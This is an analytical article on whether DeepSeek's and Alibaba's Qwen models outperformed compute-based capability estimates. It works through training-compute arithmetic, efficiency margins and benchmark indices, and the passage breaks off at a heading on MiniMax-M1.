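# Chinese AI models since DeepSeek-R1 as tests of compute-based capability estimates

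## What does it mean for a model to beat a compute-based estimate?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On published tests it came close to o1, then the best reasoning model that the American company OpenAI offered to the public. This was surprising because R1 had taken so little computation to train. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, gives about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for R1's training and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1's. Many forecasts, and some laws, use the number of training operations to judge how capable a model is likely to be. If a developer can reach the same level with a tenth of the operations, that number is a worse guide than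 its users had supposed. Chinese companies have since released more models, including Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, and each is another test of predictions based on computation.

### What training compute is, and why it predicts anything

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word. During training, a computer feeds the network one stretch of tokens after another and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the predictions. This takes many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part).

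Nearly all of the tokens come in pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. The next stage, post-training, includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates chosen examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3, a general model released in December 2024, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. Most of R1's training compute was therefore used to train V3.

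More compute usually produces a more capable model because a developer can use it to train a bigger network, which can learn more and finer patterns, or to train on more text, which contains more patterns to learn. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites both studies as the reason for tracking training compute. Regulators like the measure for a more practical reason, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out: a developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it does. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once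 its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. On Epoch AI's figures, o1 is above that threshold and R1 is below it, although the two models could do much the same things.

The connection between training compute and capability was never exact, and Erben and colleagues argue that it has loosened. Reasoning models gain ability from the computation they use while answering, which no count of training operations includes. Developers also train on text written by other models, and so benefit from compute that other developers used. The larger reason is that methods improve, so the same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year. A compute-based estimate predicts a model's capability from its training compute and release date, and has to allow for that improvement. A model beats the estimate when it performs better than predicted, with that improvement included.

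### Working out the compute from outside

Developers seldom publish a model's training compute in FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, describes two main ways to estimate it. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because DeepSeek published enough information to use both.

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. For each token that passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about another 4 FLOP. The 6ND rule therefore estimates training compute as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

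For many recent models, N needs care. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers the parameters sit in 256 separate blocks, the experts, and for each token the network picks only eight of them, plus one more that handles every token. DeepSeek stated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion for any one token. Only these active parameters do arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

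6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Somebody who put in the total parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much and well over the European threshold.

The other way starts from the hardware. A training run occupies a number of chips for a number of hours. Each chip has a peak speed, and a real run achieves only part of it, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. That part is the utilisation. So:

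training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit number format BF16. At that speed, the chips could have carried out 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations during the run. The two methods agree if the chips averaged a third of their peak speed. However, the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, which took 2.664 million chip-hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Counting only the pre-training hours raises the implied utilisation to 35%.

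A utilisation of about a third is plausible, since the usual range for large runs, according to Epoch AI, is 30–50%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could have used that range to reach a reasonable estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), published by DeepSeek's own engineers in May 2025, provides a better check. It reports a measured utilisation of 39% and 250 billion operations per token, compared with the 222 billion given by 6 × 37 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, 250 billion operations per token comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also 39% of what the chips could have done at full speed in the pre-training hours. The paper's reported speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day would complete the training in 54 days, which is consistent with the figure of less than two months in the technical report.

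All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. Outsiders can count the model's weights, which DeepSeek published, but they have to trust its figure for the number of training tokens. Epoch AI examined the figures in January 2025, when many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs, and found the suspicion implausible because the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

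### What the two methods leave out

The gap between 222 and 250 billion operations per token comes mostly from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with those before it. The 6ND rule leaves out this computation, which depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the network. For the 4,096-token stretches that Zhao and colleagues assumed, the omission is about 13%. The European Commission's guidelines allow developers to use either method within a margin of 30%, PPC Land reported, so an error of that size would be acceptable. The omission grows with longer texts, and unusually fast in DeepSeek's design. When V3 generates text, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the network after about 5,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates, compared with 50,000 for Llama 3 70B, from the American company Meta.

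A test that measures compute in FLOP also leaves out the money DeepSeek saved through its choice of number format. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of BF16's 16, and the H800 can do roughly twice as many operations per second in FP8. The 6ND rule counts operations in both formats equally, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for format in its database. V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations therefore took less chip time than the same number would have taken in BF16, which made V3 cheaper to train without lowering its FLOP count.

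In the chip-hours method, the peak speed to use depends on the number format. Epoch AI put V3's utilisation at 23%, while DeepSeek engineers Zhao and colleagues put it at 39%, but both figures describe the same run at the same speed. Epoch AI divided by an FP8 peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵, for a slower variant of the H800 than the one DeepSeek turned out to have. Zhao and colleagues divided by the BF16 peak and also counted attention. An estimate that combines the utilisation from one convention with the peak from the other can be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

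Reinforcement learning fits the 6ND rule worst of all. The model generates the training tokens itself, so published counts of training text don't include them, and Epoch AI had to estimate R1's token count. Charts in DeepSeek's paper suggested about 8,000 updates and answers averaging about 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI took the other settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions per update and 64 answers per question. That makes about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token (4 to generate the token, including attention, and 4 to learn from it), the first round of reinforcement learning comes to about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate would be half that if DeepSeek used 512 questions per update, which Epoch AI thought quite possible, and a second round of similar size would double the total.

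Adding the 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ gives 3.9 × 10²⁴, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Reinforcement learning makes up less than a sixth of the total, so even a large error in that part would change the total little. This was true in early 2025 but may not be for later models. An estimate based on chip-hours could in principle include reinforcement learning, but it would need to assume a different utilisation for that stage, because chips spend much of the time generating text, which they do inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training.

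Both methods also cover only the training run that produced the released model and exclude the experiments and failed attempts that came before it.

When a developer publishes neither token counts nor chip-hours, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This can be a sensible way to fill a gap in a database, but the resulting figure can't be used to test whether the model beat its compute-based estimate, because it already assumes the usual relationship between compute and scores. Epoch AI warns against using such figures to study how scores depend on compute.

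### The efficiency margin

To say that a model did better than its compute predicted, one needs a prediction. The simplest takes a reference model of about the same capability, with known training compute and an earlier date, and asks how much compute the same result should take by now. Let r be the efficiency rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, and t the number of years between the two models. Then:

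expected compute = reference model's compute ÷ r^t

efficiency margin = expected compute ÷ actual compute

A margin of 1 means the new model needed exactly as much compute as the trend implied, and a margin above 1 means it beat the estimate. We divide by r^t because later models should need less compute, and a developer who only keeps pace with the field should get no credit for that.

In January 2025, most analysts who needed a value for r used 3, a figure from earlier statistical work on language models. A later essay in Epoch AI's newsletter treats 3 as conservative and gives its author's best guess as about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The calculations below use 3 because the question is what an observer at the time should have expected, but they also show results for 10.

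OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, six and a half weeks before R1, so t is 0.13. With r = 3, expected compute is 4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.15, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵. Dividing this by R1's 4 × 10²⁴ gives a margin of 8.7. It would also be fair to measure t from the release of o1's preview version in September 2024, because competitors then knew that such a model was possible. This lowers the margin to 6.7.

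| Comparison | Years elapsed (t) | Margin at r = 3 | Margin at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 against o1, from the full release | 0.13 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| R1 against o1, from the preview | 0.36 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B | 0.43 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| R1 against o1, had R1 come a year after the full release | 1.00 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how much the result depends on r. If the two models were a year apart, the same tenfold saving would look like a clear success to someone who assumed 3× a year and like an ordinary result to someone who assumed 10×. This problem doesn't arise for R1 only because it followed o1 so quickly. When a model matches a rival that is a year or more old, the choice of r alone can determine whether it counts as beating the estimate.

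The weak point in R1's comparison with o1 is the compute figure for o1, which OpenAI has never published. The estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model whose compute is also estimated, and that post-training added little. Epoch AI's database labels an estimate "speculative" when it has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of 31 either way. If the o1 figure deserves that label, the true value could be as low as 1.3 × 10²⁴. R1 would then have used more compute than o1, and the margin would be about 0.3. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI had far more hardware and no obvious need to economise, but the well-known factor of ten is still a guess because only R1's figure is firm.

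R1 also fell slightly short of o1. o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported scores for both models. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably slightly better than those scores suggest, because developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models. A small gap in capability can correspond to a fair amount of compute, so a margin calculated as if the two models were equal is somewhat too high.

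The evidence is firmer for V3, the model on which R1 was built. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a model with 405 billion parameters that are all active for every token. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares the 30.84 million H100 hours Meta published for its final run with DeepSeek's 2.788 million H800 hours. Since the two chips have the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic, the ratio of 11 is close to a ratio of compute, provided that both companies achieved similar utilisation. Counting operations gives a similar ratio. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, Meta's model uses 9.8 times as many operations per token as V3, and Meta trained on a similar number of tokens. DeepSeek reported higher scores for V3 than for any other open model, including Meta's. With five months between the two releases, the margin is 6.9 at r = 3 and 4.1 at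 r = 10.

Even compute estimates labeled "confident", the best label in Epoch AI's database, can be off by a factor of 3. The margin between two models is a ratio, so it includes the errors in both estimates. If these errors are independent, the margin is uncertain by a factor of nearly 5, so a margin of 2 between two models with estimated compute is no evidence of a real difference. V3's margin over Llama should be much more exact because it comes from published hours on near-identical chips. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that DeepSeek beat the 3× trend with V3, regardless of what one concludes about o1.

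The margin also depends on how efficiently the reference model was trained. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, for example, so a margin over either would exaggerate a newcomer's efficiency. Llama 3.1 405B may have the same fault to a lesser degree, because Meta chose a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, and by mid-2024 that was already a compute-heavy choice. V3's margin over it measures the gap between DeepSeek and Meta, which was probably larger than the gap between DeepSeek and the most efficient American laboratories. In January 2025, Epoch AI guessed that those laboratories were still about six months ahead of DeepSeek in software.

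A margin also combines the effects of everything that lets a developer do more with less compute, such as better network design and better training text. Distillation, which is training on the outputs of a stronger model, can also contribute, but the student's compute total does not include the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI mentions, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. V3's post-training, which took 5,000 chip-hours, included distillation from an early member of the R1 family, and DeepSeek's total leaves out the compute used to make that model.

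### The same test at equal compute

The equal-compute test compares the capability of models trained with the same compute, while the efficiency margin compares the compute needed to reach the same capability. On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, each generation of methods traces a rising line, and better methods shift that line up and to the left. The efficiency margin measures the leftward shift, and the equal-compute test measures the upward shift.

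Epoch AI made this kind of comparison when it discussed V3. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 but scored well below it. This comparison doesn't require an efficiency rate or a reference model of exactly the same ability, which can be hard to find. The essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter compares models further apart in time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released in 2025, used about as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

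Both forms give the same answer on whether a model beat its estimate, but they may give different margins. If better methods make the line steeper as well as higher, the compute saving depends on where along the line one measures it. The same essay reports an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Those runs were tiny compared with DeepSeek-V3's, and nobody has repeated the experiment at full scale. The result is still a reason to compare models trained with similar compute where possible, and not to assume that a margin measured on small models holds for large ones.

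### Two scales of capability

Either form of the test needs a measure of a model's capability. Single benchmarks are poor measures because they go out of date within a year or two, when the best models all score near the top, and because two models have often been tested on few of the same benchmarks. Two composite scales are in wide use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows a technique from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is then:

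score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145 on the scale, where a model at 150 should score 59% on the one with the shallow slope and 72% on the one with the steep slope. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be compared, as long as enough other models link the sets. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks.

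The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, then scores other models relative to these two, with a 90% range for each model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between scores are meaningful, and in principle a ten-point gap is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index is suitable for testing compute-based estimates because its fit uses only benchmark scores, not training compute or release dates. A high ECI for a low-compute model therefore cannot be an artefact of the method.

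The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces each model's capability to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this is a simplification. For example, it shows that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on one that involved images. Many of the scores also come from testers outside Epoch AI, who set up their tests in different ways. A developer that concentrates on what the benchmarks measure will get a higher ECI than its model's overall capability warrants, and therefore a higher efficiency margin.

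The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores on a list of tests that changes between versions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial AI models, runs the tests itself in the same way for every model, which removes one source of noise. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, in force since November 2026, as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Version 3.0, from September 2025, included the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the programming test LiveCodeBench, both of which the firm dropped in January 2026. None of version 3.0's tests remains in the current version in the same form. The firm has replaced short questions with long tasks in which a model has to use software and produce files. Equal scores under different versions therefore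 do not indicate equal ability, and two models can be compared on the index only if both have scores under the same version.

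## Did Qwen3 do more than its training compute predicted?

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, fourteen weeks after R1. Qwen3 is a family of eight language models. Six are dense, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other two are mixtures of experts. The flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion in total and 3 billion active. Alibaba trained all eight on the same collection of text, so comparing them shows the effects of compute and design with data and release date held constant.

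### What Alibaba disclosed

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives both numbers needed for the 6ND rule, the parameter counts and the size of the training text. Alibaba trained the models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, almost two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The first stage of pre-training used over 30 trillion tokens of general text, the second used about 5 trillion with a higher share of science, programming and reasoning, and the third used several hundred billion from long documents. Alibaba's older models produced trillions of these tokens. One extracted text from PDF files, and others wrote textbooks, code, and questions with answers.

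Alibaba post-trained the two largest models in four stages. It first trained them to imitate long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, then trained them to answer with or without long reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The third stage lets users switch the long reasoning, which Alibaba calls thinking, on or off.

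Alibaba did not report the chip-hours, chip type, utilisation or cost of Qwen3's pre-training, so outsiders cannot check the operation count against the hardware, as they could for DeepSeek-V3.

Alibaba also disclosed little about its reinforcement learning. It reported that the mathematics and programming stage used 3,995 problems and 170 updates, and raised the flagship's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. It said that the batches were large and that the model made many attempts at each problem, but gave no numbers for either. For R1, Epoch AI assumed 1,024 problems per update and 64 answers per problem. With those settings, and with every answer running to 32,768 tokens, the limit in most of Alibaba's tests, the stage would have taken about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.3% of the flagship's pre-training compute. The later stage of general reinforcement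 learning is harder to estimate because Alibaba didn't say how many updates it took. Post-training would have to use far more than 6 × 10²² FLOP to change the comparisons below much.

### Why the flagship took less compute than a smaller model

The 6ND rule gives these figures for the flagship and for the largest dense model, whose exact size is 32.8 billion parameters:

Qwen3-235B-A22B: 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

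Qwen3-32B: 6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The flagship has seven times as many parameters but took a third less compute to train. For each token, it uses only eight of the 128 experts in each layer. The other experts require no arithmetic for that token, but they still give the flagship more room to store what it learns.

The flagship was also better than Qwen3-32B, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Before post-training, it scored higher on 13 of the 15 benchmarks that Alibaba reported, including a set of competition mathematics problems, where it scored 71.8 and Qwen3-32B scored 61.6. After post-training, with thinking on, it scored higher on 20 of 23. It lost most clearly on logic puzzles, with 80.3 against 88.8.

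The smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, allows a cleaner measurement of the same effect. It used about a quarter of the compute of the dense Qwen3-14B and scored higher on ten of the 15 pre-training benchmarks, mostly by small amounts. Since the two models had the same data and release date, the fourfold reduction in compute must come almost entirely from the mixture-of-experts design.

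### Qwen3 against Qwen2.5

A fair test of whether Qwen3 beat its compute-based estimate needs an older model of similar ability whose training compute is also known. Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, fits well. It is a dense model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Qwen3. It can be compared with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 3.3 billion parameters per token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

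Qwen2.5-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B: 6 × 3.3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The newer model used 10.9 times less compute and was released seven and a half months (0.625 years) later. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed should have fallen by a factor of 1.99 (3^0.625) in that time. The actual reduction was 5.5 times as large (10.9 ÷ 1.99). At 10× a year, the compute needed should have fallen by a factor of 4.2, and the actual reduction was 2.6 times as large.

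These margins are more reliable than R1's margin over o1, because both compute figures come from published parameter and token counts. It is harder to tell whether the two models are equally capable. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the post-trained Qwen2.5-72B on all 23 benchmarks that Alibaba reported for both. It scored 80.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 18.9 for the older model. The 5.5 figure therefore seems to be an underestimate, since the newer model outperformed the older one.

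However, Qwen2.5-72B doesn't reason at length before it answers, so some of Qwen3-30B-A3B's lead may come from the computation it does while answering. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-30B-A3B still won on 15 of the 23 benchmarks, but it lost on several knowledge tests and one test of calling software tools. Its AIME 2024 score dropped to 32.8, so most of its large lead in mathematics comes from thinking, and its lead without thinking is modest.

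Leaving attention aside, Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a third as much computation as Qwen2.5-72B to answer the tests in Artificial Analysis' index, so the newer model did not simply move computation from training to use. It generated about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, but each token took about a twentieth of the arithmetic.

Comparing the models before post-training is a stricter test, and there the newer model was slightly behind. It scored higher on only five of 15 benchmarks and averaged 69.5, against 70.2 for the older model. It gained most in programming, by nearly 8 points on one test, and lost nearly 5 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. So "surpassed" is accurate only for the finished models. The tenfold saving still holds, but an average over a different mix of subjects could make the newer model look clearly worse.

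Qwen2.5-72B is dense, like Llama 3.1 405B, which makes it easy to beat on efficiency. Alibaba already had a mixture-of-experts model in that generation, Qwen2.5-Plus, with 37 billion active parameters. Its pre-trained version averaged 70.0 on the same 15 benchmarks. If Alibaba trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens, it took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5.6 times as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The margin then falls to 2.8 at 3× a year and 1.3 at 10×. This comparison probably gives the better estimate of how much Alibaba's methods improved between the two generations.

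Distillation is the remaining difficulty. Alibaba put only its two largest models through the four stages of post-training. The other six, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned from those two. They first imitated answers that the larger models had written. Then they wrote answers of their own, and training adjusted their predictions, token by token, towards a larger model's. Alibaba measured what this saved by trying both approaches on Qwen3-8B, from the same starting point:

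| Training method for Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 score | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 74.4 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better model in a tenth of the chip-hours, but that figure excludes training the larger model. Adding the flagship's entire 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Qwen3-30B-A3B's total would cut its compute saving over Qwen2.5-72B from 10.9 times to 1.4, and the margin to 0.7. That counts too much compute against one model, since Alibaba would have built the flagship anyway and used it to teach several. But a company without such a teacher could not have made Qwen3-30B-A3B with 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

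This problem affects the pre-trained models less, because the distillation came later, but older models wrote part of their training text. If a model the size of Qwen2.5-72B wrote this text, each trillion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train Qwen3-30B-A3B. Alibaba didn't give the sizes of the models that wrote the text, and all eight Qwen3 models were trained on it.

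All these comparisons measure Alibaba against its own earlier work, and a comparison with DeepSeek gives a different result. Alibaba called its flagship cost-effective because, before post-training, it beat DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15 benchmarks with about two thirds of the active parameters. But the flagship was trained on 2.4 times as many tokens, so its training compute was about 45% higher. With thinking on, it beat R1 on 17 of 23 benchmarks with about 20% more compute. If Qwen3 and R1 were equally capable, the margin would be 0.6 at 3× a year. Qwen3 was somewhat better, so the real margin is higher, but there is no sign that it is far above 1.

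The same flagship also beat o1 on 17 of the 23 benchmarks. Using Epoch AI's speculative 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 gives a margin of 5.5. The choice of rival thus changes the result about ninefold:

| New model | Reference model | Compute saving | Margin at r = 3 | Margin at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen2.5-72B | 10.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen2.5-Plus | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
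| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the flagship's compute added | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | o1 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Qwen3 beat a 3× trend if we use Alibaba's previous generation as the reference and don't count the teacher's compute toward the small model's total. But it did not repeat R1's leap, because DeepSeek had already shown by January 2025 what a model could do with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's flagship used slightly more compute and was slightly more capable.

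### From the July 2025 update to Qwen4-Max

In July 2025 Alibaba updated several Qwen3 models, splitting the thinking and non-thinking modes into separate versions with the same parameter counts as before. It released the weights, and *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists the updated flagship among public models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a related family that also handles images, compares the old and new versions of Qwen3-4B. Without thinking, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 41.7 to 62.0. The April flagship, with over five times the active parameters, had scored 62.9 in the same mode. With thinking, the small model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 65.6 to 81.3. If Alibaba started from the same pre-trained network, as the unchanged size suggests, all of these gains came from further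 post-training, and the 6ND figure for pre-training is the same for both versions.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, again with open weights. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.8% of Qwen3-32B's compute. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that the pre-trained model beat Qwen3-32B on most benchmarks but used 9.3% as many chip-hours. That is about an 11-fold saving in chip time, compared with 26-fold in FLOP. A network this sparse probably keeps chips less busy, because each expert gets only a small share of the work. At 3× a year, the four and a half months between the two models would account for a 1.5-fold saving. The actual saving was about 17 times that in FLOP and 7 times that in chip-hours.

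According to the same announcement, Qwen3-Next took less than 80% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's chip-hours, so Qwen3-30B-A3B must have taken at least 11.6% of Qwen3-32B's. The 6ND rule predicts 10%. Unless Qwen3-Next took far less than 80%, most of Qwen3-30B-A3B's saving in arithmetic carried over to chip time.

Alibaba became less open with its largest models. Qwen3-Max, also from September 2025, has over a trillion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens but kept the weights closed. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* gives no active parameter count and says only that utilisation was 30% better than for the previous Max model. If the active share was the same as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 8 × 10²⁴ if the share was as small as in Qwen3-Next. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between these estimates. On either estimate, Qwen3-Max took more compute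 than Qwen3-235B-A22B, yet it scored just behind that model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. One likely reason is that the thinking version of Qwen3-Max was still in training.

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). Its flagship has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The series also includes open models, such as a pre-trained version of a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team published under a permissive licence. Information about the flagship's compute came six months later, when the Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compared it with that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 6 billion active parameters. Flash-Next used about a third as many tokens as the flagship and a ninth of the FLOP. Before post-training, Flash-Next led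 the flagship on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the other six.

That is a margin of about 5.2 at 3× a year and 2.8 at 10×, close to the margin of Qwen3-30B-A3B over Qwen2.5-72B. This comparison is better evidence in two respects. Both models are mixtures of experts, so the saving cannot come from abandoning a dense design, and thinking and distillation in post-training don't affect the result. But it is still a developer's comparison of its own models on benchmarks it chose.

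The paper also tests one possible cause with equal compute. The team trained small models, each with 3 billion active parameters, on 480 billion tokens. A model in which every layer compared each token with all earlier ones averaged 49.9 over nine benchmarks. The average rose to 53.8 when three quarters of the layers instead used Gated DeltaNet, a method that compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. These runs were much smaller than a full training run, and the change would not by itself explain a ninefold saving.

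In 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights, parameter count, design and training data of Qwen3.7-Max, according to the newsletter article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August it disclosed more about Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that this was the first Max model with downloadable weights, although the open version handles only text. The Qwen team's model card lists the layers, experts and attention heads but not the number of training tokens, whereas the card for Qwen3-Next stated that it was trained on 15 trillion. Each trillion tokens would add 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP to Qwen3.8-Max's total, so the model passed 10²⁵ FLOP if Alibaba used more than about 17.5 trillion. If Alibaba used 36 trillion, as it did for Qwen3, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

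Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship, released on 16 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that it is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion total parameters, but gives no active parameter or token count. On DeepSWE 1.1, a programming benchmark, Alibaba reported a score of 75.7, up from 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max three and a half months earlier. The two models have the same total parameter count, which suggests that Qwen4-Max may also have the same 95 billion active parameters, and perhaps even the same pre-training. If the pre-training is the same, the gain came from post-training, but outsiders can't tell unless Alibaba publishes more.

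| Release | Parameters (total / active) | Training tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 flagship, April 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36 trillion | open |
| Updated flagship, July 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36 trillion for the original | open |
| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 80B / 3B | 15 trillion | open |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | over 1T / not given | 36 trillion | closed |
| Qwen3.5 flagship, February 2026 | 397B / 17B | about three times Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's | open |
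| Qwen3.7-Max, 2026 | not given | not given | closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | not on the model card | open, text only |
| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 2.4T / not given | not given | closed |

Estimating compute from hardware may become harder too. In November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Even if Alibaba published the chip-hours, the range of utilisation usually assumed might not apply to those chips.

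## What did MiniMax-M1 reveal about the cost of reinforcement learning?

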